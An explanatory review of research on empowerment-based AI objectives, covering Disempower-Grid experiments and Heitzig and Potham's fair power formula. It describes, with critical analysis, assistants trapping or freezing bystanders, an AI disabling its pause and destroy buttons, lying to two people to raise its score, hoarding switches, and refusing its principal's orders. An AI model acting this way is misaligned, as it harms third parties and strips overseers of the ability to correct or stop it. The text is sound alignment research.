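The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. The reference assistant in the experiments chooses its actions uniformly at random. This differs from having no assistant, because a random assistant also pushes boxes and sometimes frees or blocks people by chance. Harms's formula instead compares the AI with one that does nothing, so the two comparisons can give different results for whether someone has lost power.

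### What the score measures

The experiments estimate empowerment more crudely than the definition suggests. For each possible first move, the program simulates the person making that move while everyone else moves at random. Everyone, including the person, then moves at random for the remaining steps. The score is how much information the first move gives about where the person ends up, so it ignores how well the person could have chosen the later moves.

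In the example below, a person can step in four directions or stay put, nobody else is nearby, and the walls and boxes don't move. The third column gives empowerment in the original sense, where the person can plan all three moves. The last column gives the information carried by the first move when the other two are random.

| Where the person stands | Cells within 3 moves | Empowerment over 3 planned moves | Information in the first move |
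|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 25 | 4.64 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Long corridor, both ways open | 7 | 2.81 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Corridor with a box on one side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Corridor with a box on each side | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two measures rank these situations in the same order, so the estimate is good enough to detect that a box has trapped somebody. But the proportions differ. One box in the corridor reduces the person's empowerment by 29% under the original measure and by 63% under the estimate. Percentages of empowerment lost or gained in these experiments are therefore hard to compare with the bits in the two-household example.

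As Yang and colleagues stress, the estimate still has one advantage over counting reachable places. If an assistant carried the bystander from room to room as it pleased, every room would remain reachable, so the count would stay the same. But the bystander's empowerment would fall, because their own moves would no longer affect where they ended up.

### The theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove a result about when disempowerment occurs, their Theorem 4.3. It concerns what they call local tradeoff actions. Such an action raises the user's total empowerment from that point on by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both compared with the reference assistant. Every assistant will take some of these by accident. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes them than the reference assistant would in the same situations, with later steps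 counting for less. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be a limit on what the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. Then

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_B>0$$

If the assistant takes 4 extra tradeoff actions and the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits from each, the total loss is at least 1.2 bits. If the assistant's other actions benefit the bystander by no more than 1 bit, the bystander ends up worse off.

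The theorem mostly follows from the definitions. It doesn't establish how often assistants will take such actions, which the experiments are meant to measure. The proof doesn't use the user's gain, $\delta_U$, so an assistant that hurt the bystander without benefiting anyone would satisfy the same inequality. The gain matters because it explains why training on the user's empowerment would make these actions more frequent.

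The theorem also seems to have a gap, if one reads the definitions literally. Suppose the reference assistant would leave the bystander with 4 bits in total. The trained assistant opens a route that would be worth 10 bits to the bystander if the reference assistant then took over. It then closes part of the route for the user's sake, which leaves the bystander with 5 bits. By the definitions, opening the route is a gain of 1 bit, from 4 to 5, and closing part of it is a loss of 5 bits, from 10 to 5. The losses exceed the gains, so the theorem implies that the assistant has disempowered the bystander, who in fact has 1 bit more than under the reference.

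The gain from opening the route already accounts for the later closure, which is then counted again as a loss. One could fix this by judging each action by what would happen if the reference assistant took over immediately afterwards. Opening the route would then count as a gain of 6 bits and closing part of it as a loss of 5, which gives the right total. This works if a person's score depends only on where everyone and everything is, as it does in the experiments.

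### How often the bystander lost

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability. An embodied assistant occupies a cell and can only move boxes next to it, while a non-embodied one can move any box from anywhere. Some assistants can also freeze the bystander in place.

The experiments compared two objectives for the assistant. One is the user's empowerment, and the other, called goal inference, rewards the assistant for making the user more likely to reach their goal. The goal-inference assistant observes the user's goal, so it has little to infer despite the name. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

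| Capability level | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 31% | 58% |
| 4 (highest) | 27% | 96% |

The abstract gives these results as a range, 27–96%, but the 96% comes from goal inference. An assistant that maximized its user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in at most 56% of layouts, and least often at the highest level of capability.

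The rate didn't rise steadily with capability under either objective. Under empowerment it rose and then fell twice, and under goal inference it dipped slightly before the jump to 96%. Each figure comes from 100 layouts, so the gaps of 6 and 5 points between the objectives at the two lowest capability levels could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of 27 and 69 points at the higher levels could not.

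These results are mildly encouraging for an AI that serves its principal's power. In these gridworlds, an ordinary assistant, which knows its user's goal and pursues it, was at least as bad for bystanders as one that keeps the user's options open, and often much worse. However, much of this difference seems to come from how the assistant models the bystander, so the results are a poor guide to more capable systems.

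The percentages are shares of layouts and don't reflect the size of the loss, so a layout where the bystander lost a little mobility counts as much as one where they spent most of the episode stuck.

### How the assistant caused the losses

Yang and colleagues identify four ways this happened. The simplest is blocking, where the assistant puts a box, or itself if it has a body, in the bystander's way. In a case detailed in an earlier version of the paper, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, where it shuts the bystander into a hallway. The assistant could pull the box back but never does. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had merely stepped aside.

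Narrowing passages is a milder form of the same thing. The bystander can still get where they are going, but by fewer routes. In the corridor example, a single box on one side leaves the person a way out but still removes more than half of their score.

The assistant can also harm a trapped bystander by not freeing them. Freeing the bystander doesn't increase the user's empowerment, so the assistant has no reason to spend time on it. This neglect counts as disempowerment partly because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the neglect would not count as a loss.

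The last way is freezing the bystander, which is the closest thing in these grids to one person using an AI to disable another. In the earlier version, a non-embodied assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so when trained only on the user's empowerment. As training went on, it froze the bystander more and the user's empowerment rose.

In the newer experiments, the assistant that maximized empowerment had less incentive to freeze the bystander, because the program calculates the user's score by simulating the user's next few steps with the bystander moving at random. A bystander moving at random only occasionally gets in the user's way, so freezing it adds little to the score. The real bystander in the grid follows a short path to a goal and may well be heading through the same narrow gap as the user. The goal-inference objective rewards the user's progress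 towards the goal, so an assistant trained on it benefits whenever freezing the bystander clears that gap. This probably accounts for much of the 96%.

The lower figures for empowerment are therefore partly due to an error in the assistant's objective, which underestimated how much the bystander mattered to the user. A more accurate model of other people, which would normally make an assistant better at its job, would here give it a stronger reason to freeze them. Outside the grid, an AI that understood how a competitor stood in its principal's way would likewise have more reason to interfere with the competitor than one that treated them as background noise.

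Restricting the assistant didn't reliably protect the bystander either. In the earlier version, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, yet it disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Because it couldn't pull a box back out of a corner, the weaker assistant could also cause losses it couldn't undo.

### Counting the bystander's empowerment too

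The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\big(J_U(\pi_A)+J_B(\pi_A)\big)$$

Van der Heiden and colleagues proposed a joint objective of this kind in 2020 to help cooperating agents coordinate. Such an objective protected the neighbour in the two-household example, but in the gridworld the layout determines whether the assistant can help both people at once.

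Yang and colleagues tested the joint objective on 110 variations of a single grid with a hallway. They had designed the grid by hand to contain a bottleneck, and they varied only the positions of the goals and of a key that a person had to collect before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box there.

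In those 106 layouts, the assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Over all 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than under the empowerment-only objective, and the bystander's was significantly higher. In the one layout shown in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

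The 52% may be the share of layouts where the bystander's empowerment didn't rise, rather than the share where it did. An appendix to the earlier version lists 51 layouts where it rose (48%) and 55 where it didn't (52%). This hardly affects the conclusion, because the effects were small in both groups. According to the appendix, the bystander's empowerment ended 2.1% above the level with a random assistant in the layouts where it rose, and 0.6% below in the rest, which is within the range of chance. The joint objective mostly returned the bystander to where a random assistant would have left them.

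The early conference abstract promised extensions that "enable an assistant to empower one person without harming another". The later results are less encouraging, since protecting the bystander lowered the user's score. In the hallway case, the assistant could have helped the user just as well without shutting anyone in. If that were typical, it would be enough for the assistant to choose, among the actions that help the user equally, the one that is kindest to others. The drop in the user's reward suggests that many layouts are not like that. Some of the drop may instead come from valuing the bystander's bits the same as the user's, because the assistant will then sometimes work for the bystander when it could be helping the user.

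Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts this loss to the user might be better aligned with society's values, but they leave open whether an assistant should do so. Few people would pay for an assistant that devoted half its effort to bystanders. Giving the bystander a smaller weight would reduce the user's loss, but the assistant would then take more from the bystander whenever the user stood to gain enough.

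The earlier version points out another difficulty, which is that the assistant has to know what each bystander can do to calculate the joint score. That is easy with one bystander who has only a few possible moves. The manager's scheduling assistant would have to know which meetings every colleague might want to hold. If the manager and twenty colleagues were all weighted equally, the manager's interests would also make up less than a twentieth of the score.

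### What the grids leave out

Nobody in Disempower-Grid can accumulate resources. The user can gain access to cells but can't store them, and a key only lets its holder into the goal. With 25 cells, a person's position can carry at most 4.64 bits, so the user has little left to gain once they can move freely. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can harm a bystander while empowering a user, but they don't test whether the assistant would keep accumulating resources. A closer test would include a resource that keeps its value when the user collects it and that the bystander also needs, as in the two-household example.

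The 3-step horizon matters for the same reason, because it largely removes the incentive a far-sighted assistant would have to take things before its user needs them. The results don't show whether larger grids would make the bystander safer, by providing more ways around a box, or less safe, by giving the assistant more to gain.

The simulated people are also simpler than real ones. A real bystander who kept finding the hallway blocked would complain, wait for the assistant to leave or start moving the boxes, but the simulated one just keeps looking for a path. Such resistance might protect bystanders, since provoking it would make life harder for the assistant's user, but it could also teach the assistant to treat bystanders as obstacles. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept everyone's behaviour fixed to show that disempowerment can arise even in the simplest case.

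The user never gives the assistant an order or switches it off, so these experiments test the effects of maximizing the user's power without testing corrigibility. All of the harm is unrequested, because the user cannot ask the assistant to freeze the bystander. The user also cannot object to the freezing.

Outside the simulations, assistants affect other people in ways that a gridworld doesn't model. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of existing research, describes a case where someone impersonated an assistant's user and got the assistant to broadcast false claims about another person. It also describes families who share an assistant, where parents can read their children's prompts and sometimes require them to ask permission before using it. By the measure in Disempower-Grid, the person targeted by the false claims might lose nothing, because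 they could still go wherever they liked. Their loss would show up only in a measure that included what other people were willing to do for them.

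## Heitzig and Potham's objective, which counts the power of everyone affected

In the gridworlds, an assistant that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's mostly stopped harming the bystander. But with a plain sum, a large enough gain for one person can still make up for leaving another with nothing. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a formula that counts everyone the AI affects and gives the most weight to the people with the least power. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham also wrote the CAST paper with Harms.

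Their AI tries to keep many possible goals within everyone's reach, using a model of the world and a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal. It has no task of its own and doesn't try to guess what anybody wants. Heitzig and Potham hope it would still follow orders, because people have more power when an AI does what they tell it to.

An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), has nearly the same formulas but justifies many of them as convenient design choices. The 2026 version derives most of them from axioms. It also leaves out the earlier version's small gridworld test and takes the model of human behaviour as an input instead of building one in.

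### From goals to one person's power

A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about, such as all the states in which they own a bicycle. A person's capability for a goal $g$ is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise it is

$$C_h^g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, between 0 and 1, makes distant goals count for less. The capability is 0 if the world has reached a final state without the goal. If a person has an 80% chance of attaining a goal in two steps and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, their capability is 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65.

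The expectation covers what the person would actually do, including their mistakes. A goal that the person doesn't know how to reach therefore counts for little, as it does in the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues limit to what an agent knows. The axioms allow other functions, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

A person's power adds up their capabilities for all the goals they might have:

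$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, the same as their empowerment in simple cases. The exponent ζ must be above 1, because one axiom requires reliable options to count for more than uncertain ones. For example, a person choosing between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, has four goals with a capability of 1/2 each. At ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits. A choice between two certain results gives 1 bit.

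People make mistakes, so offering them more options can reduce their power. If the AI chooses how many options to offer, and $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the one they want, the best number is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or about 19 when $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. The argument that more resources can never lower a principal's power assumed that the principal always finds the best option, so it fails here unless the AI can withhold the extra options.

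### Combining people

The next formula combines everyone's power at a given moment:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

When the inequality aversion ξ is 1, the score depends on a sum in which each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain. Someone who can attain only one goal adds 1, and someone who can attain seven adds 1/7. A smaller sum gives a higher score. Making one person extremely powerful can therefore lower the sum by no more than the small amount that person was adding.

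Heitzig and Potham derive this form from several axioms. One is that the score must stay the same if people swap places, so the AI's owner counts no more than anyone else. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population must not change the score. A third is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score, as long as the stronger person remains at least as strong as the weaker one.

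In the two-household example, the AI's principal and a neighbour start with 3 units each, and a household with $m$ units can attain $m+1$ goals. With ξ = 1, and ignoring delays, the scores are:

| What the AI does | Sum over both households | Score $P$ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1.00 |
| Takes 1 unit from the neighbour | 1/5 + 1/3 | 0.91 |
| Takes 2 units | 1/6 + 1/2 | 0.58 |
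| Takes all 3 units | 1/7 + 1 | −0.19 |
| Collects 4 unowned units for the principal | 1/8 + 1/4 | 1.42 |
| Collects 4 unowned units and shares them equally | 1/6 + 1/6 | 1.58 |

So the AI's best choice is to leave the neighbour's units alone. It still has a reason to gather unowned resources, but it would share them. If the formula counted only the principal, $P$ would equal the principal's own power, and the AI would again favour seizing the neighbour's units.

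The plain sum of both households' bits already protected the neighbour, but inequality aversion matters when the gains are larger. Suppose two people have two options each, and the AI could take away one person's choice to give the other a million options. The plain sum would rise from 2 bits to about 20. Under the new formula with ξ = 1, the total would rise from 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to 1 + 1/1,000,000. A higher total means a lower score, so the AI does not make the trade.

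Heitzig and Potham generalize this in their Corollary 4.1. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up by any increase in the power of $k$ other people who have 1 bit each, provided that

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With ξ = 1, this protects a person from losing all choice when one other person would benefit, but not always when two would. If three people have two options each, the reciprocals of their option counts add up to 1.5. If the AI leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two people five options each, the sum falls to 1.4. The AI prefers a lower sum, so it goes ahead.

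Protecting someone against a thousand such beneficiaries takes a ξ of about 10, and protecting them against eight billion takes about 33. But with ξ = 10, no gain for a second person who has 1 bit could make up for taking even a tenth of a bit from the first. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and defend them by arguing that everybody has certain minimal rights.

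The corollary covers only a person's last bit of power. In the 2025 version, where ξ is 1, Heitzig and Potham calculate that when two people have the same large number of options, giving two options to the second makes up for taking one from the first. A neighbour with plenty of options could therefore still lose some to the principal, as long as the principal gained slightly more.

### The future, and soft maximization

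The AI also has to weigh power now against power later, and certain outcomes against risky ones. It does this with a long-term score:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ sets how much weight the AI gives to later moments. The parameter η makes it prefer steady power over time. With η = 1 and ignoring the discount, a score of 1 bit on each of two days adds 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while 2 bits on one day and 0 on the other adds 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. Lower totals are better, so the AI prefers the steady scores. The parameter ρ makes it prefer certainty in a similar way. The axioms also allow the opposite preferences, so Heitzig and Potham chose to make the AI averse to uneven and uncertain power.

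Finally, the AI chooses its actions by soft maximization, which means choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always choosing the highest-scoring one:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term score the AI expects after action $a$. If $\beta_r$ is 0, the AI acts at random, and as $\beta_r$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

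| Parameter | What a higher value does | Value in the 2025 gridworld test |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | Gives distant goals more weight | 0.99 |
| ζ | Favours reliable options over uncertain ones | 2 |
| ξ | Protects the least powerful more | 1 |
| $\gamma_r$ | Makes the AI care more about later power | 0.99 |
| η | Favours steady power over time | 1.1 |
| ρ | Makes the AI avoid uncertainty more | 1 (implied by the formula) |
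| $\beta_r$ | Makes the AI choose the best action more often | 5 |

Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully might sacrifice those aspects. But soft maximization also weakens the neighbour's protection. Suppose the AI can take 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the neighbour's units, after which the units stay where they are, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. With $\beta_r$ = 5, it leaves the neighbour alone only 51% of the time. It takes one unit 37% of the time, two units 12% and all three about 1%. Raising $\beta_r$ to 50 cuts its chance of taking anything to about 4%, but an AI that gets the same opportunity every day will still take something eventually.

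Heitzig and Potham (2025) discuss a more dramatic version, in which an AI handling many switches will occasionally flip one that destroys the world. They suggest that the AI could plan as if it were likely to make mistakes later, which would keep it away from dangerous switches, and then use a higher $\beta_r$ when it acts. That should also help the neighbour, though a softly maximizing AI still has some chance of choosing any action.

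### How the AI would share resources

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI dividing a resource that gives people power between two people will generally prefer an equal split. For example, suppose each unit gives 1 bit of power, which they consider plausible for money that can pay other people to make choices in one's favour. Splitting ten units equally gives a total of 1/32 + 1/32 and a score of 4 bits. Giving all ten to one person gives a score of about 0, because the other person is left with no choices.

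The exception is a resource that becomes much more useful as one person gets more of it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 example, $m$ units give a person $m^2$ bits, and lower totals are better. If two people split one unit equally, each gets a quarter of a bit and the total is 1.68. If one person gets the whole unit, the total is 1.5, so the AI concentrates the resource. With two units, the equal split is better, at 1 against 1.06. The AI is therefore most likely to favour one person when a resource is scarce and small amounts of it are nearly useless. For instance, half the price of a factory may be of little use to its owner.

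### Refusing the principal

The AI applies the same reasoning to its own principal's property. Suppose the principal has 5 units and the neighbour has 3. Moving one unit from the principal to the neighbour raises the score from 1.26 bits to 1.32, so the AI has a reason to do it whether or not the principal agrees. If the neighbour had 5 units and the principal 3, the AI would take a unit from the neighbour.

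The AI would also refuse some orders. Suppose the households have 3 units each again, and the AI would take all the neighbour's units if the principal ordered it to. The principal would give that order if they had one of the three goals that need 4, 5 or 6 units. The AI treats all eight goals as equally likely, so the neighbour would keep their units with probability 5/8. With ζ = 2, each of the neighbour's three goals that need units counts for (5/8)², or 0.39, and the neighbour's effective number of goals falls from 4 to 2.17. The principal can now attain seven goals, but the total is 1/7 + 1/2.17 = 0.60, which is worse than the 0.50 if the AI always refuses. An AI that can make binding promises would therefore promise the neighbour not to obey.

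Under CAST, the same AI would report the harm to its principal and ask what to do. Neither proposal lets the AI both protect the neighbour and fully obey the principal, because here carrying out the order would harm the neighbour.

The AI may also refuse the principal for their own good. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI can give a person a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. When the person can otherwise attain 100 goals and the AI's $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others.

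Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to behave much like an ordinary obedient assistant when an order affects nobody else. An AI that waits for a command gives its owner more options than one that acts by itself, so it obeys, though it may ask for confirmation. If the owner chooses wrongly 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, the AI in the 2026 version asks once before acting. In the 2025 version, which discounted delays slightly differently, it asked twice.

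In *Reaction to Empowerment is almost all we need*, a forum post about an earlier proposal for AI that empowers others, a commenter worries that such an AI might "paralyze" people. Heitzig and Potham would answer that their AI eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could never attain the goal. But the calculation behind that answer assumes $\gamma_r$ = 0, so the AI considers only power at that moment.

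In the earlier example of Alice's kitchen, ten dishes restock every day, and a feast would permanently reduce them to three. If the AI expects Alice to order each of her eleven options equally often, it will let her have the feast only if $\gamma_r$ is below 0.3 (with ξ, η and ρ all 1). Heitzig and Potham used 0.99 in their test, and at that value the AI refuses. So the objective seems to have the same hoarding problem that Harms found in his formula, even when no third party is involved.

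Heitzig and Potham also sketch a compromise in an appendix. The AI would serve its current principal but could not take any action that reduced the long-term power of everyone combined below its present level. In the two-household example, this rules out taking the neighbour's units on their own but allows the AI to collect unowned units and give them all to the principal.

The rule would sometimes allow theft as well. Suppose a single action would collect three unowned units and take one from the neighbour. The principal would have 7 units and the neighbour 2, for a total of 1/8 + 1/3 and a score of 1.13 bits. The starting score is 1, so the action is permissible. If the AI collected the unowned units first, the score would rise to 1.35, and taking the neighbour's unit afterwards would break the rule. A limit on each person's loss would prevent this, but it would also block some otherwise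 harmless actions that cause somebody a small loss.

### Pausing and destroying the AI

The off-switch also creates a conflict between protecting people and obeying one of them. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, one person has a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. The person can attain more goals while the AI is active. Only pausing can be undone. For most values of the parameters, the AI disables the destroy button, and it leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use the buttons too often or considers its own help too valuable.

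In their numerical example, the person's power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. The AI leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to keep it paused less than about 9% of the time. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it.

The 2026 proof describes these amounts of power in bits but puts them into a formula that fits only numbers of goals, which is how the 2025 version defined them. The difference matters, because in bits a working pause button doubles the number of goals a person can attain, while in the 2025 version it adds just one. If the AI's help multiplies the number of goals by $F$, the person keeps it paused a share $p$ of the time, and ξ, η and ρ are 1, the corrected condition for leaving the pause button working is

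$$\gamma_r\,p\,(F-1)<1$$

An AI that only doubles a person's goals will now essentially always accept being paused, but one that multiplies them by eight will disable the button if it expects to spend more than about 14% of the time paused. The correction doesn't change the conclusion about the destroy button or the unwelcome pattern that the AI becomes harder to pause as it becomes more useful.

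Proposition 10 has only one person in it. If $N$ other people benefit equally from the AI but only the owner has the pause button, the same calculation gives

$$\gamma_r\,p\,(F-1)<\frac{1}{2N+1}$$

With 100 other people and an AI that doubles the number of goals each person can achieve, the AI disables the button if it expects the owner to keep it paused more than about 0.5% of the time. Each pause now takes the AI's help away from 101 people and gives only the owner more control. Counting third parties therefore makes this AI less corrigible, even though the same rule stops it from robbing the neighbour. Disabling the button is arguably right if, say, the other people rely on the AI for medical care. But the decision depends on the AI's own estimate of how useful it is, and an AI that overestimated how much it was helping would most need to be paused.

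Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it has a small chance of breaking down or becoming corrupted at any moment. This should discourage it from making people dependent on it, so they would lose less if it were paused. They haven't shown how the assumption would change the results for the buttons.

### Power for the AI, and false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham concede that the AI might gain more power than the people it helps. In the 2025 version, they give the example of an AI that opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The AI gives them those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would only delay opening the next box. It uses the ones it keeps only when that lets it open more boxes. The formula measures only human power,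 so it doesn't penalize the AI for accumulating switches.

Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem as long as people's power increases too. If the model of the world is correct and the AI keeps following the objective, perhaps it isn't. But if either assumption fails, the AI already controls most of the switches, and people are less able to correct it than if the AI had never opened the boxes.

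The AI may also score higher by deceiving people about each other. In another 2025 example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both refuse, each has a 1/6 chance of attaining their goal. If only one refuses, that person succeeds for certain and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance. When both have accurate beliefs, one cooperates and the other refuses. But if the AI makes each believe that the other will refuse, both cooperate, because each expects a 1/3 chance from cooperating and only 1/6 from refusing. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, accurate beliefs give a score of −3.3 bits and the false ones give −1.8, so the AI has a reason to lie to both people.

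Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the AI's beliefs. They also argue that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase people's power as the formula measures it. This is weak reassurance for the person whose chance of success fell from 1 to 3/4 because of a lie.

### Whom to count, and what to count

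The score depends heavily on who is in the population, and Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. For example, two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1 bit. If a third person is born with 2 bits and the AI starts counting them at birth, the score falls to 0.42, so the AI has a reason to prevent the birth. If the AI had already been counting the future person as someone with 0 bits, the birth raises the score from −0.58 to 0.42, so the AI has a reason to encourage it. It seems wrong for a counting rule to decide whether the AI prevents or encourages births.

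The list of possible goals matters just as much. Suppose the AI's list for the neighbour leaves out every goal that requires units. The neighbour then appears to have only one attainable goal both before and after a seizure, so the total falls from 1/4 + 1 to 1/7 + 1 and the AI takes everything. Heitzig and Potham propose deriving the lists from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. This avoids collecting data on individuals but could miss someone with unusual needs.

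They also describe a version that needs no list of goals because every possible state of the world is a goal. The problem with the 1,024-setting dial then returns, since each setting counts as a goal. Suppose the AI has one such dial to give away and can redistribute the two households' six units. It scores highest by giving the dial to one household and all six units to the other. The household with the dial appears very powerful, even though it has lost everything it could use.

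*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, supports this concern. It does not claim that Heitzig and Potham's measure of one person's power, or either of the other two measures it studies, would be a safe objective by itself. It refers to a companion manuscript on how an AI maximizing this kind of measure could game the choice of goals. In its simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. It models a single human, so it doesn't test how people's power should be combined.

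The AI also has to predict what people would do, and it scores higher if it predicts that they are capable. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" models of the world that lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Errors about third parties could be especially hard to notice, because the principal who sees the AI's work would often have no reason to complain.

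The scores can be calculated exactly only in small worlds. Heitzig and Potham promise a follow-up paper on estimating them in larger ones, and note that with ρ = 1 the long-term score can be computed step by step, which should help. Research on empowerment, the older measure, suggests that estimation will be difficult. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) found that a language model asked to score empowerment directly tended to mistake variety in outcomes for control over them, and gave scores that were too high. Estimates from a method that learned from the agent's experience differed from a direct calculation by 0.7% to 28%.

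The larger experiments so far concern AIs that increase their own power. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach situations from which they could carry out many skills, and report that an agent built a house in Crafter, a survival game. They wanted to produce behaviour, including gathering resources, that theory predicts but experiments had rarely shown.

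The only experiment in Heitzig and Potham's two papers is the 2025 gridworld, in which a robot shared the grid with one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Nobody else was in the gridworld, so the experiment did not test the part of the formula that protects third parties.

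## Power concentration when an obedient AI serves a few people

Heitzig and Potham's AI would sometimes refuse its principal, because its objective includes everyone's power. An AI built only to be corrigible would not refuse, so if it works as intended, what happens to everyone else depends on what its principal wants. The danger is power concentration, in which a few people gain control over others and existing checks can no longer limit that control. This can happen even if the AI never acquires anything without being ordered to.

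### Why correction doesn't settle the outcome

In 2018 a contributor to an online forum compared a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah who sincerely wants to help his followers and would stop if they told him to. They trust him completely, but he is far cleverer than they are, and under his guidance they might settle into a life of bliss before asking whether they should do something about animal suffering, for example. The contributor thought such an AI would greatly improve human life and avoid wiping out humanity, but could still lead to a far worse future than people might have had.

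A critic replied that being able to stop the messiah matters a great deal. If a corrigible messiah poisoned a few followers, they could order him to stop, whereas an incorrigible one would carry on. But the critic accepted that deference makes the outcome depend on how well the human, rather than the AI, reasons about what is good, and that human has to cope with having their power multiplied several times over. The two eventually agreed on this, and that people should use such an AI to stabilize the world before giving it very general instructions.

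The poisoning example assumes that the person who can stop the messiah wants the followers to live. If he answers to one man who wants them dead, they gain nothing from his willingness to be corrected. Correction only fixes what the principal regards as a mistake. The argument that corrigible AI could concentrate power builds on this:

1. Correction works, so the AI does what its principal wants.
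2. The AI lets the principal do much more than before, including things that used to require other people's consent.
3. Some principals will want things that harm others, or will start to want them once they are within reach.
4. The people harmed cannot correct the AI, so they have to stop the principal, who is now much stronger than they are.

The AI's objective matters most at step 2. An AI that follows instructions increases its principal's power only as far as the principal asks, while one that maximizes that power might act unasked, as in the example of the firm owner on holiday.

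Some definitions of corrigibility blur this difference. The 2018 exchange began with the researcher Paul Christiano's list of things a corrigible AI should help its user do, which includes acquiring resources and keeping effective control of them. The critic stressed that control stays with the human. This addresses the fear that the AI will keep the resources, but it doesn't protect the people who had them before.

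### Choosing the principal

Harms accepts most of this argument. He separates misuse, where the AI serves a tyrant or a terrorist group, from mistakes, where the AI ends up with goals nobody intended, and he considers mistakes far more dangerous. He thinks misuse is a well-understood problem that humanity could solve with enough motivation, by keeping control of the AI in the hands of wise and benevolent representatives. If nobody could resist corruption while holding that much power, he argues, corrigibility is the wrong strategy and people should switch to one less open to misuse.

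Harms's example of a biological weapon shows how much depends on who the principal is. If a principal orders one, the AI should check repeatedly that they understand the consequences, and then build it. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Harms explained that the AI would refuse an ordinary user. The principal has told it to help users, but the weapon could kill everyone, including the principal. The public is therefore protected from users only because the principal wants to be safe. The same reasoning would not lead the AI to refuse a user who asked for a weapon that could harm only the principal's enemies.

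Harms sketches a use for a corrigible superintelligence that would itself concentrate power. The principal might ask it to find every source of catastrophic risk and devise the least invasive remedy for each. One remedy he imagines for rival AIs is a swarm of airborne nanomachines that monitors the world's computers and melts any that someone is using to build a dangerous AI. Temporary copies of the AI would review the data and then erase themselves to protect people's privacy. He also suggests gentler plans, such as asking the AI to help world leaders reach agreement, and says he hasn't thought deeply about any of them. But a principal who controlled the swarm could redefine "dangerous" to include a rival's computers, and a corrigible AI would accept the new definition after checking that the principal meant it.

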